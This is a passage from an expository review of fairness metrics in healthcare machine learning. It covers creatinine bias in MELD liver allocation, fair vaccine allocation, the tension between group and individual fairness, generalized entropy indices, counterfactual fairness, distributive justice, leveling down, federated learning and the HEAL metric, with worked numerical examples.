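The creatinine term puts women at a disadvantage. In the invented example used earlier for counterfactual criteria, a woman with a creatinine level of 1.1 had the same kidney damage as a man with a level of 1.3. If their other results match, the man scores 9.57 × ln(1.3 / 1.1) = 1.6 points more and would be ahead of her for the next suitable liver.

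A version the US adopted in 2016 added blood sodium but kept this problem. MELD 3.0, which replaced it in July 2023, adds 1.33 points for women. It also includes albumin, a protein the liver makes, and caps creatinine at 3.0 instead of 4.0. Creatinine has a larger weight in the new formula, so with normal albumin it gives the man in the example 1.9 more points than the woman. Her 1.33 points reduce his lead to about half a point.

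The correction gives every woman the same number of points, whether or not creatinine understates her own kidney disease. Liu and colleagues suggest the more direct remedy of measuring kidney function with cystatin C, a blood marker they describe as gender-neutral. Even with a better score, women would still face an obstacle, because they are smaller on average and a small patient often can't take a liver from a much larger donor.

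### Vaccines

Unlike a donated liver, a vaccine can also protect people around the recipient. *Promoting Fair Vaccination Strategies Through Influence Maximization* (Neophytou, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) uses this effect to simulate who should have been vaccinated first against COVID-19 in the areas around Philadelphia, New York and Chicago. The simulation had enough doses for 5% of the population and allocated them to whole neighborhoods of 600 to 3,000 people. Phone location data from March 2020 showed how residents moved between their neighborhoods and places such as restaurants and gyms.

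Their basic method simulates an outbreak that starts in each neighborhood and counts the resulting infections per resident. It picks the neighborhood with the highest count, then repeatedly adds the one that would cause the most further infections per resident, until the doses run out. A second version gives each racial group a share of the doses equal to its share of the population. Others do the same for income groups, or give more weight to infections in older neighborhoods, where more people would die.

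Neophytou and colleagues treat race and income differently from age. In their view, nobody should face a higher risk because of race or income, but older people should get priority because COVID-19 is more dangerous to them. They had to make this moral judgment before they could measure fairness.

To measure fairness, they compare each group's actual share, p, with its share of the population, q:

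D = Σ p × log(p / q)

The sum runs over all groups, and a value of 0 is perfect. The term p is the group's share of residents in the vaccinated neighborhoods for "equal treatment", and its share of infections for "equal outcome".

All the strategies based on simulated outbreaks prevented more infections than vaccinating random neighborhoods or those with the oldest residents, and adding fairness rules made little difference to the total. In the Philadelphia area, a 5% reduction meant about 18,000 fewer infections, while vaccinating the neighborhoods with the oldest residents first left Black residents with about 6,000 more infections than expected from their share of the population. The strategies that divided doses equally by race also came closest to equal infections by race. The best overall compromise combined race and age in Philadelphia and New York, but income and age in Chicago.

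These results come from simulations that leave out people's reluctance to be vaccinated. The measure D also does not distinguish a group that gets too little from one that gets too much. If a group makes up 30% of the population, D is 0.026 (with natural logarithms) when it gets 20% of the doses and 0.023 when it gets 40%. A city that sent extra doses to a group at higher risk would therefore look about as unfair as one that sent that group too few.

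### "Distributive" in organizational justice

"Distributive" has another meaning in research on organizations, where distributive justice is about whether people get fair outcomes, procedural justice is about whether procedures are fair, and interactional justice is about how staff treat people. Andreswari, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and Mendling (2026), in *Fairness in Healthcare Processes*, applied these categories to 413,893 visits to a Boston emergency department. They classified decisions about where patients went when they left the department as distributive, and deviations from the usual sequence of care as procedural.

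The study provides little evidence about how the department shared scarce resources, because its records did not include resource allocation or staff workload. It tested whether decisions differed between groups of patients whom nurses had judged equally urgent, which is close to group fairness. Among patients of medium urgency, these decisions were strongly linked to language (0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1) and insurance (0.37), but only weakly to race (0.07).

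The strong links may partly reflect how the hospital kept its records. Andreswari and colleagues combined the emergency data with hospital admission records and kept "unknown" as a category. If patients who went home were more likely to have no recorded language or insurance, the missing information would be linked to the decision. The researchers also had no data on patients' other illnesses and advise caution in interpreting the differences.

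## Metrics that are both group and individual

Some metrics fit both group and individual fairness. One is unawareness, which Balakrishnan and colleagues treat as individual fairness and Liu and colleagues as group fairness.

### Unawareness

Balakrishnan and colleagues apply unawareness to pairs of patients. They exclude the sensitive attribute when judging how similar two people are, so a woman and a man whose records differ only in sex are identical, and an unaware model gives them the same score. Liu and colleagues instead apply unawareness to the model, listing it beside mutual information as a way to check that the attribute has been removed.

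Unawareness guarantees equal scores only for pairs like this woman and man, not equal results for groups. But people usually adopt it to benefit groups and judge it by group results. Balakrishnan and colleagues judged it this way using the COMPAS data on reoffending, comparing a policy that ignored race with two policies that limited the causal effect of race on the decision to detain a defendant. Of the three, ignoring race narrowed the racial gap in detention rates the most, but it also reduced total reward the most.

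Under conditional statistical parity, if a hospital treats every recorded characteristic except sex as a legitimate factor, women and men with identical records must have equal flag rates. An unaware model, which does not use sex, always meets this condition. Unawareness can therefore be classified as a group criterion for the smallest groups that the records allow, or as an individual criterion for patients with identical records. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Progress and Prospects for Fairness in Healthcare and Medical Image Analysis*, report that unawareness is losing support among researchers.

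### When similar treatment produces equal rates

Under the similarity condition, two patients' chances of a place may differ by no more than the distance between them. Dwork and colleagues proved that this rule guarantees near demographic parity between two groups exactly when the earthmover distance between the groups is small. The earthmover distance is the smallest average distance that one group's patient records would have to move for their distribution to match the other group's.

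If a rule satisfies the similarity condition, the gap between the groups' flag rates can't exceed the earthmover distance. When no two patients are more than 1 apart, some rule that satisfies the condition has a gap equal to that distance, so the limit can't be any lower.

In the earlier invented example, men have 0.2 mg/dL more creatinine than women with the same kidney damage. Suppose that kidney damage is equally common and severe in both sexes, and that the hospital uses the raw difference in creatinine as the distance. Matching the women's values to the men's means moving them all by 0.2, so the earthmover distance is 0.2. The hospital could satisfy the similarity condition and still give women a 20 percentage point lower chance of a place. If it first subtracts 0.2 from the men's values, the earthmover distance is 0 and the similarity condition guarantees parity.

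The clinic falls between these two cases. With the difference in risk score as the distance, these moves turn group A's scores into group B's:

| Patients in group A who move | From | To | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 40% | 24 |
| 70 | 80% | 0% | 56 |
| 200 | 10% | 0% | 20 |

Dividing the total of 100 by the 1,000 patients in group A gives an earthmover distance of 0.10. A rule that satisfies the similarity condition can therefore have a parity gap of up to 10 percentage points. Giving each patient a chance of a place equal to their risk score reaches this limit, with average chances of 20% in A and 10% in B. The hospital's actual flags have a gap of 7 points, but the theorem doesn't cover them because the 20% threshold breaks the similarity condition.

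Dwork and colleagues describe a much worse case, in which a lender advertises loans on good or bad terms. A minority makes up 10% of the population. The distance between people reflects something like credit scores and divides everyone into two clusters that are far apart. The low-scoring cluster contains 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority. If the clusters are at distance 1, the earthmover distance between the two groups is 0.8. The lender could then offer good terms to 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority while treating all similar people alike.

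Also requiring parity doesn't work well here. If the whole minority were in the low-scoring cluster, the lender could satisfy both parity and the similarity condition only by treating nearly everyone the same. Dwork and colleagues suggest requiring parity, keeping the similarity condition within each group and relaxing it between groups. Another option is to change the distance so that the strongest members of the disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other group. Subtracting 0.2 from men's creatinine is a change of this kind, made for a physiological reason.

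Parity doesn't guarantee similar treatment either. A company can interview enough minority candidates to achieve parity but deliberately choose weak ones, then use their poor results to justify later discrimination.

### One index with two parts

Economists have long used indices to measure how unequally a population shares its income. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, applied a family of these, the generalized entropy indices, to algorithms. They replaced income with the benefit that each person gets from a prediction:

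Benefit = prediction − true outcome + 1

If a flag and an illness each count as 1, a missed patient has a benefit of 0, a correctly classified patient has 1, and a healthy patient with a flag has 2. The version of the index that they used in their experiments is:

Index = 1 / (2n) × Σ [(b / μ)² − 1]

Here n is the number of patients, b is a patient's benefit and μ is the average benefit. The index is 0 if everyone benefits equally.

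The clinic's model missed 60 patients, classified 1,770 correctly and flagged 170 healthy ones. The average benefit is 2,110 / 2,000 = 1.055, and the average squared benefit is (1,770 × 1 + 170 × 4) / 2,000 = 1.225:

Index = ½ × (1.225 / 1.055² − 1) = 0.0503

To find the between-group part, the hospital gives every patient the average benefit of their group, which is 1.04 in A and 1.07 in B:

Between-group part = ½ × [½ × (1.04² + 1.07²) / 1.055² − 1] = 0.0001

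The remaining 0.0502 is inequality within the groups. The two parts always add up exactly to the index, which is not true of the better-known Gini index. At the clinic, differences between groups account for only about 0.2% of the total.

Closing the gap between the groups can increase total inequality. If the hospital flagged 30 more healthy patients in group A, both groups would have an average benefit of 1.07 and the between-group part would be 0, but the index would rise to 0.0546. If it found 30 of A's missed patients instead, the averages would also be equal, but the index would fall to 0.0415. Speicher and colleagues tested existing fairness methods on data about income and reoffending. Methods that removed inequality between groups sometimes increased it within groups, and could leave total inequality higher than ordinary training did.

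A small between-group part is weak evidence of fairness, because missed patients and false alarms cancel out in a group's average benefit. A group with 100 of each has the same average benefit as a group with no errors. The average benefit equals 1 plus the flag rate minus the prevalence, so the between-group part is zero whenever the gap in flag rates equals the gap in prevalence. This condition is Eva's base rate tracking, applied to flags instead of scores.

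The results also depend on the benefit scale. A value of 2 for a false alarm suits loans, since a person who gets a loan undeservedly has gained something. It's hard to defend at a clinic, where a healthy patient given a place may get only needless tests. Speicher and colleagues accept that the values should vary with context, and they give different scales for different criteria. The second row of the table uses the clinic's own weighting, in which a false alarm does a quarter as much harm as a true positive does good. The third and fourth rows use Speicher and colleagues' scales for demographic parity and equal sensitivity.

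| Benefit scale | Index | Between-group part | Better-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed 0, correct 1, false alarm 2 | 0.0503 | 0.0001 | B |
| Missed 0, false alarm 0.75, correct 1 | 0.0182 | 0.00004 | B |
| Not flagged 0, flagged 1 | 1.94 | 0.0146 | A |
| Ill patients only: missed 0, flagged 1 | 0.125 | 0 | Neither |

The same flags favor group B, group A or neither, depending on what counts as a benefit.

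Speicher and colleagues call the whole index a measure of individual unfairness, but it ignores who receives each benefit. They consider this anonymity an advantage, although it prevents the index from detecting a swap of flags between equally ill patients. The hospital can calculate the index from the confusion tables alone, so the whole index is a group metric by Gao and colleagues' description of group criteria. It also has a distributive side, since *Impacts of Individual Fairness on Group Fairness* (2022) lists the Pigou-Dalton principle among the axioms behind the index, and Balakrishnan and colleagues classify that principle as distributive.

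### Does counterfactual fairness amount to parity?

Counterfactual fairness concerns a single patient and demographic parity concerns groups, yet Rosenblatt and co-author R. Teal Witter call the two "basically" equivalent.

One half of their claim is that counterfactually fair predictions satisfy parity. In the creatinine example, a fair score depends only on kidney damage. If kidney damage has the same distribution in women and men, so do the scores, and any threshold flags the same share of each group. Kusner and colleagues had already given conditions under which this holds. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it for the Berkeley admissions case, assuming that no hidden factor influences both the sensitive attribute and the other variables (no confounding). Under that assumption, decisions that fail a parity test are also counterfactually unfair. At Berkeley, this is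 true even if the gap is due only to applicants' choice of course.

With confounding, a counterfactually fair score can violate demographic parity. Suppose that ancestry influences both a kidney donor's recorded race and whether the donor carries a harmful gene variant. In this causal model, changing the donor's race does not change the gene, so a score that uses only the gene is counterfactually fair. But if the variant is more common among Black donors, the score flags a larger share of them, which violates demographic parity.

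The other half of the claim is that anyone can turn a prediction that satisfies parity into a counterfactually fair one. Rosenblatt and Witter do this by declaring the prediction to be the patient's hidden background factor. The new model returns this factor, which by construction doesn't change with the attribute. Ricardo Silva, a co-author of the original paper on counterfactual fairness, objects to this step in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, arguing that putting a model's output in a causal graph does not make it a real cause.

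Silva also gives a counterexample, which works for creatinine. A hospital could score patients by how many standard deviations their creatinine lies above the average for their sex. If creatinine follows a bell curve in both sexes, the scores of women and men have the same distribution, so parity holds at every threshold. A woman who scores 2 would have an expected score of 2 × ρ as a man, where ρ is the correlation between people's actual creatinine and the level they would have if they were of the other sex. The score is counterfactually fair if ρ is 1, because she would also score 2 as a man, but unfair if ρ is 0.5, because her expected score would be only 1. No experiment can measure ρ, because nobody can observe the same person as both a woman and a man.

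The disagreement is narrower than the two papers' titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified a causal model. Their result covers the case where they can choose the causal model themselves. Silva has the better argument for medicine, because a hospital can't choose the causes of kidney disease to fit its score.

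Rosenblatt and Witter also compared three methods for counterfactual fairness with simple methods that adjust scores group by group. Two of the simple methods were fairer, more accurate and faster on several datasets. Silva objects that they replaced one of the three original methods with unawareness, a very different rule.

Their experiments led them to a criterion that combines group and individual fairness by requiring a model to keep the order of individuals *within* each group. This would rule out Räz's folded scores, which reverse the order of some patients in the same group. The criterion can also conflict with counterfactual fairness under some causal models.

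### Vignette tests

Vignette tests of language models are individual tests, because researchers compare each case only with the same case under a different description. But the results are usually about groups, like the averages over 500 cases that Omar and colleagues reported. The comparisons match the individual version of the causal criterion that Balakrishnan and colleagues defined, and the averages match the group version.

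As with counterfactual parity, opposite effects on different patients can cancel out in an average. A study with repeated runs, like that of Zack and colleagues, could report both the average effect and the share of patients for whom the label matters.

### Is the difference only a matter of detail?

Liu and colleagues mention a debate about whether group and individual fairness differ only in how finely they divide patients. They suggest considering several attributes at once as an intermediate step, which creates intersectional groups such as older Black women.

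Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, point out that group metrics protect the "average" member of a group and offer no guarantee to smaller groups within it. Here are invented flag rates for 400 patients:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 20% |
| Group B | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 20% |
| Both groups | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The model satisfies parity between A and B and between men and women, but a woman in A is a third as likely to be flagged as a woman in B. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. The between-group part of the generalized entropy index reveals it when patients are divided into smaller groups. If a flag counts as a benefit of 1, this part is 0 for A and B, 0 for the two sexes, and 0.125 for the four subgroups that combine both attributes. If every patient is a separate group, it is 2, the whole index.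 Speicher and colleagues prove that dividing groups further can never reduce the between-group part.

In practice, the patients soon run out. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 subgroups, so the hospital's 2,000 patients would provide about two each.

Xu and colleagues explain that group and individual fairness still differ when each group contains only one patient, because group fairness then requires the same result for every patient, while individual fairness requires it only for similar patients. With groups of one, demographic parity means flagging everybody or nobody, and equal opportunity means flagging every ill patient or none.

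Equalized odds for groups of one is the same as the similarity condition with a distance of 0 between patients with the same diagnosis and 1 between all others. A distance that also took account of age, symptoms or test results would allow two ill patients to have different chances of a positive prediction. Equalized odds and the similarity condition therefore differ in which patients count as comparable, as well as in how many are compared at a time.

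*Equitable Allocation of Healthcare Resources with Fair Cox Models* (Keya et al., 2020) defines three kinds of fairness for survival models. The individual and group kinds both apply to the hazard, a score for how soon a patient is likely to have the event the model predicts, so the two can conflict.

Suppose group A has one mild and two severe patients, and group B has two mild and one severe. If the model gives mild patients a hazard of 1 and severe patients a hazard of 3, equally sick patients get the same hazard, but the average is 2.33 in A and 1.67 in B. A developer could make both averages 2 by lowering the hazard of A's severe patients to 2.5 and raising that of B's to 4, but then equally sick patients would get different hazards.

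### Is the conflict only apparent?

Reuben Binns argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that conflicts between the two come from different beliefs about why groups differ. Once people agree on the reason, they can find both an individual and a group measure that fit it.

In one example, a college admits students partly by test scores, and applicants from group A score lower on average. If the college believes that unjust barriers cost them 100 points, it can require equal admission rates. Or it can use an individual measure and treat an applicant from A with 1,500 points as similar to one from B with 1,600. If it believes that the gap comes from personal choices, it can compare raw scores or require equal calibration. Binns summarizes the options like this:

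| Why the groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Distance based on raw data | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Distance adjusted for group | Demographic parity |

Metrics in different rows can conflict, and two group metrics can conflict in the same way. In the COMPAS dispute, calling for equal false positive rates reflected a belief in structural bias, while relying on calibration meant accepting the difference in reoffending as harmless.

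The argument works well when injustice or biology distorts a measurement. If creatinine understates women's kidney disease, a hospital can adjust how it measures the distance between women and men, or check whether equally sick women and men get transplants at the same rate. Both would serve the same purpose.

This approach works less well when injustice makes people ill. Binns's examples are college places and loans, where unjust barriers make people look less deserving than they are. Suppose that group A has twice as much disease as group B because its members live with polluted air. This cause is unjust, so according to the table the hospital should use demographic parity, but equal flag rates would take places away from ill people in A. The hospital would do better to use calibrated scores, even though it would then flag more people in A.

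Many differences also have several causes. Binns presents the two rows as the ends of a spectrum and concedes that it is hard to establish how much of a gap is unjust. If unjust barriers caused half of the 100-point gap, the college could adjust scores by 50 points, but demographic parity would still treat the whole gap as unjust.

The two kinds of measure aren't interchangeable even when people agree about the cause. If everyone at the hospital accepts that the disease is more common in group A for biological reasons, the table allows either equal calibration or a distance based on raw data, but only the distance could reveal a swap of scores between equally ill patients in the same group.

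## Group metrics that are also distributive

Group metrics usually compare how much of some good each group gets, such as places at a clinic or correct diagnoses. Anyone who calls a difference between groups unfair also takes a view on how that good should be shared, which is the subject of distributive fairness.

### Benefit, claim and pattern

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, argue that every group metric contains four choices:

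- what counts as a benefit, and how large it is
- which groups to compare
- who has a claim to the benefit, for example because of need or merit
- which pattern of sharing is just, such as equality

They give a value to each of the four cells of the confusion table. A group's benefit is then the average value among those of its members who have a claim:

Group's benefit = E(value | has a claim, group)

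Three familiar criteria fit this formula, each with equality as its pattern. These are the clinic's results:

| Criterion | Value | Who has a claim | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1 for a place, 0 for none | Every patient | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Equal opportunity | 1 for a place, 0 for none | Ill patients | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Predictive parity | 1 if ill, 0 if healthy | Flagged patients | 0.67 | 0.47 |

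Demographic parity treats a place as equally valuable to ill and healthy patients, which makes more sense for a routine check-up than for a specialist clinic. Equal opportunity ignores healthy patients, so a needless biopsy doesn't count as a harm. Predictive parity is the oddest of the three, because only patients the model flags have a claim, and an ill patient it misses has none. It is easier to understand as a rule that a place should achieve the same amount, on average, in both groups.

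Using 0 and 100 instead of 0 and 1 would not change this, but the translation works only if a place is worth the same in group A as in group B.

Baumann and colleagues then replace equality with other patterns. Suppose a hospital can choose between four models that find different shares of the ill patients in each group:

| Model | Group A | Group B | Gap | Lower of the two | Total, counting the lower twice |
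|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 30 | 60 | 210 |
| 2 | 62% | 62% | 0 | 62 | 186 |
| 3 | 70% | 64% | 6 | 64 | 198 |
| 4 | 85% | 63% | 22 | 63 | 211 |

Equality favors model 2, and maximin favors model 3. Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse-off group, favors model 4 if the weight is 2. Sufficientarianism requires only that every group reach a minimum, so it accepts all four models if the minimum is 60%. The benefit, groups and claims are the same for all four principles.

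The choice of benefit matters just as much. In an example from Baumann and colleagues, a new drug cures cancer but gives some patients serious side effects. Over one year, an untreated patient loses 0.4 years of healthy life, a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8, and a treated patient without them loses none. On average, the drug helps only patients with a more than 50% chance of avoiding side effects, so the hospital treats those patients.

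Patients in a minority group are more likely to have side effects, so fewer of them get the drug. To reach demographic parity, the hospital would have to treat minority patients whose chance of avoiding side effects is below 50%. A patient with a 30% chance would expect to lose 0.56 of a year with the drug, instead of 0.4 without it. If the hospital also treated fewer majority patients, both groups would be worse off.

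This result depends on the invented values. If side effects took away 0.6 of a year instead of 0.8, the drug would help anyone with at least a one in three chance of avoiding them, and treating more minority patients could be good for them. Baumann and colleagues concede that such values are hard to set in practice. They also note that their framework compares group averages, which can hide differences within a group. The framework does not cover Robert Nozick's theory of justice, in which a fair distribution depends on how people came to own things.

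Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, use the framework to find the best trade-offs between fairness and the decision-maker's goal. However the model is built, these trade-offs come from applying a separate threshold for each group to each person's probability of a good outcome. In one of their examples, a training method arrived at group-specific thresholds without access to the sensitive attribute.

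Some of the thresholds are upper limits, so the benefit goes to people with a lower chance of success instead of those with a higher chance. Equality can produce this result because, if group A is better off, giving the cancer drug to patients in A who will probably suffer side effects lowers A's average and narrows the gap. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also identifies cases in which rules meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

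### Equal allocation and equal performance

The survey *Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2025) uses principles of distributive justice to sort fairness concerns into two classes, equal allocation and equal performance. At the clinic, the shares of patients flagged (24% and 17%) concern allocation, and the equal sensitivity of 80% concerns performance.

Parity metrics fit the first class and performance metrics the second. Liu and colleagues reviewed 467 papers, of which 417 used a parity or performance metric. On this reading, all 417 used a distributive metric, but Liu and colleagues counted only 18 papers that did.

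Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) write in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that theories of distributive justice tend to deal with scarce resources that are used up when someone receives them. A narrower definition based on this would include the allocation of livers, but it would exclude most of the 13 federated learning papers that Liu and colleagues call distributive, because a shared model isn't used up. It would include demographic parity when a clinic has 164 places for 410 flagged patients, but not when every flagged patient gets a place.

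Distributive metrics still differ from the usual group metrics in a few ways. Their recipients can be hospitals, they allow patterns other than equality, and they can reward contributions. Even these features fit Baumann and colleagues' framework fairly well. It allows claims based on merit, so a hospital's contribution of data can serve as its claim to a reward. The usual group metrics lack an explicit decision about which good is being distributed and in what pattern, but anyone who uses them can supply it.

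### Worst-group performance

The simplest way to give a group metric a maximin pattern is to report the result for the worst-served group. Baumann and colleagues cite two training methods, one by Martinez and colleagues and one by Diana and colleagues, that aim to minimize the highest group error rate rather than equalize error rates between groups. A hospital that already calculates sensitivity by group can report the lowest figure without collecting new data.

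The lowest figure can mislead if there are many small groups. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 80% in each of ten groups, and a hospital tests it on 25 ill patients from each. By chance alone, the worst group's measured sensitivity would usually be below 70%. A disease may also be harder to detect in one group for biological reasons, so a low result there doesn't prove that the developers neglected that group.

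Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025), in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, ask developers to choose a "fairness goal" before they correct a disparity, either the egalitarian principle, which minimizes the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups, or maximin. They prefer maximin if the worse-off group is large or if the model's errors put it at greater risk of serious complications.

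Their own example is a model that warns of circulatory failure up to 12 hours ahead in intensive care patients in Bern. Men made up 65% of the patients in its data, so they planned to check its performance by sex. They had no data on ethnicity or income, so they could not calculate worst-group results for groups defined by either.

Hoche and colleagues also describe maximin as a minimum standard that even the worst-off group must meet, which is closer to sufficientarianism. With a minimum of 60%, model 1 in the earlier table would pass, although model 3 does better for the worst-off group.

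### Leveling down

Model 2 has no gap, but both groups would be better off with model 3 or model 4. Philosophers call it leveling down when equality comes from making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that methods for enforcing group fairness often do this.

They describe an imaginary lung cancer model with lower sensitivity for Black patients than for White patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it finds 60% of future cancers in Black patients and 80% in White patients. The developers first flag more Black patients whose scores were just below the threshold. This raises sensitivity for Black patients to 70%, and the developers decide that going further would cause too many false alarms. They could close the remaining gap of 10 percentage points by removing flags from White patients until sensitivity for them is also 70%.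 For every 100 White patients with a future cancer, the model would then miss ten more, and no Black patient would benefit.

Developers can produce this result unintentionally. Equal sensitivity can hold at any level, even 0%, and training methods usually select the most accurate model that meets the criterion. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least. If a model flags everyone above 50%, removing the flag from a patient who scored 55% lowers the expected number of correct predictions by only 0.1, while adding a flag for a patient who scored 10% lowers it by 0.8. Changing uncertain predictions in both groups therefore reduces accuracy less than raising one group to the other's level.

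Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on data about income and credit. In the examples they show, the gap shrank because the disadvantaged group's results rose and the other group's fell. They accept that this alone does not prove leveling down, because the other group's loss might have been necessary for the disadvantaged group's gain. Fairness reports often give only the size of the gap, so readers can't tell which groups gained or lost.

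Stronger evidence comes from a study by Zietlow and colleagues, which Mittelstadt and colleagues cite. It found that most fairness methods in computer vision came closer to equal opportunity by lowering average sensitivity in every group. None of those examples is medical, but tests of federated learning on patient data show similar results.

### Hospitals as groups and as recipients

In a federated learning project, each hospital's patients form a group, and the hospital itself receives a model. The review *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* found that 19 of 38 studies dealt with fairness between institutions. These studies started from the principle that every hospital deserves an equitably performing model, whatever its size.

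FedUFO, a method from Zhang and colleagues, gives a weight to every group, which can be a hospital, a set of patients who share an attribute, or both. After each training round, it increases the weight of groups where the model makes larger errors. One setting limits how far the weights can move. When the limit is zero, the method is ordinary federated averaging. With no limit, it minimizes the errors of the worst-served group, which is maximin. A second setting divides the emphasis between hospitals and patient groups.

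One measure of unfairness is the standard deviation of accuracy across groups. With two groups, the sample standard deviation always equals the gap in accuracy divided by √2. Liu and colleagues classify a spread in accuracy across hospitals as distributive fairness and a gap in accuracy between women and men as group fairness, but with only two hospitals, these are the same calculation apart from a constant factor.

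Zhang and colleagues simulated the hospitals by dividing four medical datasets. The table shows the shared model's accuracy on two of them, "Support" (records of 1,000 seriously ill hospital patients) and "Fetal" (2,123 records of fetal heart monitoring). AFL is an older fairness method. In most rows, the figures for the better-served hospital were derived from the reported spread.

| Data | Method | Worse-served hospital | Better-served hospital | Gap in points |
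|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Federated averaging | 54.3% | 68.8% | 14.5 |
| | AFL | 62.9% | 66.4% | 3.5 |
| | FedUFO | 64.8% | 65.7% | 0.9 |
| Fetal | Federated averaging | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 |
| | AFL | 94.2% | 95.9% | 1.7 |
| | FedUFO | 96.5% | 97.6% | 1.1 |

On the Support data, FedUFO nearly closed the gap, and overall accuracy fell only from 65.6% to 65.0%. But the test was very small. The percentages match test sets of 35 patients at one hospital and 125 at the other. If those sizes are right, FedUFO classified four more patients correctly at the smaller hospital and five fewer at the larger one.

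On the fetal data, AFL leveled down. It narrowed the gap between the hospitals but was less accurate than federated averaging at both. FedUFO was more accurate than federated averaging at the worse-served hospital. These differences are small, and AFL's drop at the worse-served hospital amounts to about two patients.

A larger difference appeared between racial groups in data on 6,882 Brazilian patients with COVID-19:

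| Method | Gap between racial groups | Sensitivity in the worst-served group | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.318 | 36.1% | 62.3% |
| AFL | 0.267 | 28.5% | 59.2% |
| FedUFO | 0.160 | 61.6% | 61.5% |

AFL had a smaller gap than federated averaging but found fewer of the cases in the worst-served group, so a hospital that looked only at the gap would think AFL was fairer. FedUFO improved both numbers and lost less than one point of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues call the gap "equal opportunity", but their printed formula is for predictive parity, so it isn't certain which gap they calculated.

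Their test of "attribute-level" fairness on the same data is less informative because the two groups were patients who died and patients who survived. Federated averaging was right for 46% of one group and 83% of the other, and FedUFO for about 63% and 65%. The difference between the methods reflects a trade-off between missed deaths and false alarms, so it isn't evidence of fairness between social groups.

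### Replies in favor of parity

Mittelstadt and colleagues note that most egalitarians are pluralists, who value people's welfare as well as equality. A pluralist can say that model 2 is better than model 4 in one respect and still choose model 4. So the objection doesn't defeat egalitarian philosophy, but it still applies to a metric that measures only the gap.

A gap between groups is useful as a warning even if closing it is a poor target, as Mittelstadt and colleagues accept. A gap in sensitivity gives a hospital reason to look for missing data, a biased device or a poor label. A strict requirement for equality might also push developers to collect better data instead of making the model worse. Baumann and colleagues argue that better data will still reflect inequalities in society, so the conflict may remain.

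Parity is also easier to defend when the good is scarce. If a clinic has 164 places, any place that group A loses can go to group B, so lowering A's share does not level down. The levelling-down objection is strongest for diagnosis, where missing a cancer in one patient does not help another.

Inequality can also cause indirect harms, such as stigma or conflict between groups. Hoche and colleagues think every performance gap deserves ethical attention, even one that favors a disadvantaged group, although they don't think every gap needs correcting. But Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that leveling down can itself cause stigma and weaken solidarity. They propose "leveling up" instead, by setting a minimum rate for every group, such as a sensitivity of at least 75%. This is a sufficientarian rule, and someone has to choose the minimum.

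### HEAL: better performance where health is worse

Other researchers think that equal performance is the wrong aim because some groups start with worse health. Schaekermann and Horn (2024), in *HEAL*, describe a method from Google for testing whether a model works better for the groups with the worst health outcomes. Developers choose the groups and a measure of performance. They then measure existing health differences and the model's performance in each group, and check whether the order of the groups from worst to best health matches their order from best to worst performance.

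Spitz, Chelliah and colleagues (2024), in *Health equity assessment of machine learning performance (HEAL)*, define the metric precisely:

HEAL metric = P(R > 0)

R is a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if the model tends to perform better for groups with poorer health. The researchers resample the test cases many times, calculate R each time, and report how often it is positive.

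They tested a model that suggests diagnoses for 288 skin conditions from three photos, demographic information and a short medical history. The test set had 5,420 cases from the US and Australia. They counted the model as correct on a case if any of its top three diagnoses matched the diagnosis of a panel of three dermatologists. They measured the health of racial and ethnic groups by years of life lost to early death. For sex and age groups, they also counted years lived with disability.

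| Groups compared | Conditions | HEAL metric |
|---|---|---|
| Race and ethnicity | All | 80.5% |
| Sex | All | 92.1% |
| Age | All | 0.0% |
| Age | Skin cancer | 73.8% |

The poor result for age came from conditions other than cancer. People aged 70 or over had the worst health outcomes from these conditions, but the model did not perform best for them.

The percentages measure how certain the ranking is, not how large the difference is. With two sexes, R can only be 1 or −1, so 92.1% means that the model did better for the sex with worse outcomes in about 92% of the resamples. With enough test cases, an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point could score close to 100%. A model that performed identically for both sexes would score about 50%, although a parity metric would rate it perfect.

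Schaekermann and Horn also show that leveling down can raise the score. Suppose group A has worse health than group B. A model with 75% performance in A and 70% in B gets a higher score than one with 75% in A and 80% in B, although nobody is better off with it. They therefore recommend adding a Pareto condition, under which no group's performance may fall below its current level.

Of the four patterns, HEAL is closest to prioritarianism, but it defines the worst-off group by its health, while worst-group performance defines it by the model's results. The two can therefore favor different groups. If the clinic's model had a sensitivity of 80% in group A and 70% in group B, worst-group performance would improve only if sensitivity rose in group B. The model would already satisfy HEAL if group A also had the worse health outcomes.

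Better diagnosis may not narrow a health gap. If people in one group die of skin cancer because they can't get an appointment, a more accurate model will help few of them. Schaekermann and Horn say that HEAL doesn't model causes, so it can't estimate an AI model's effect on health.

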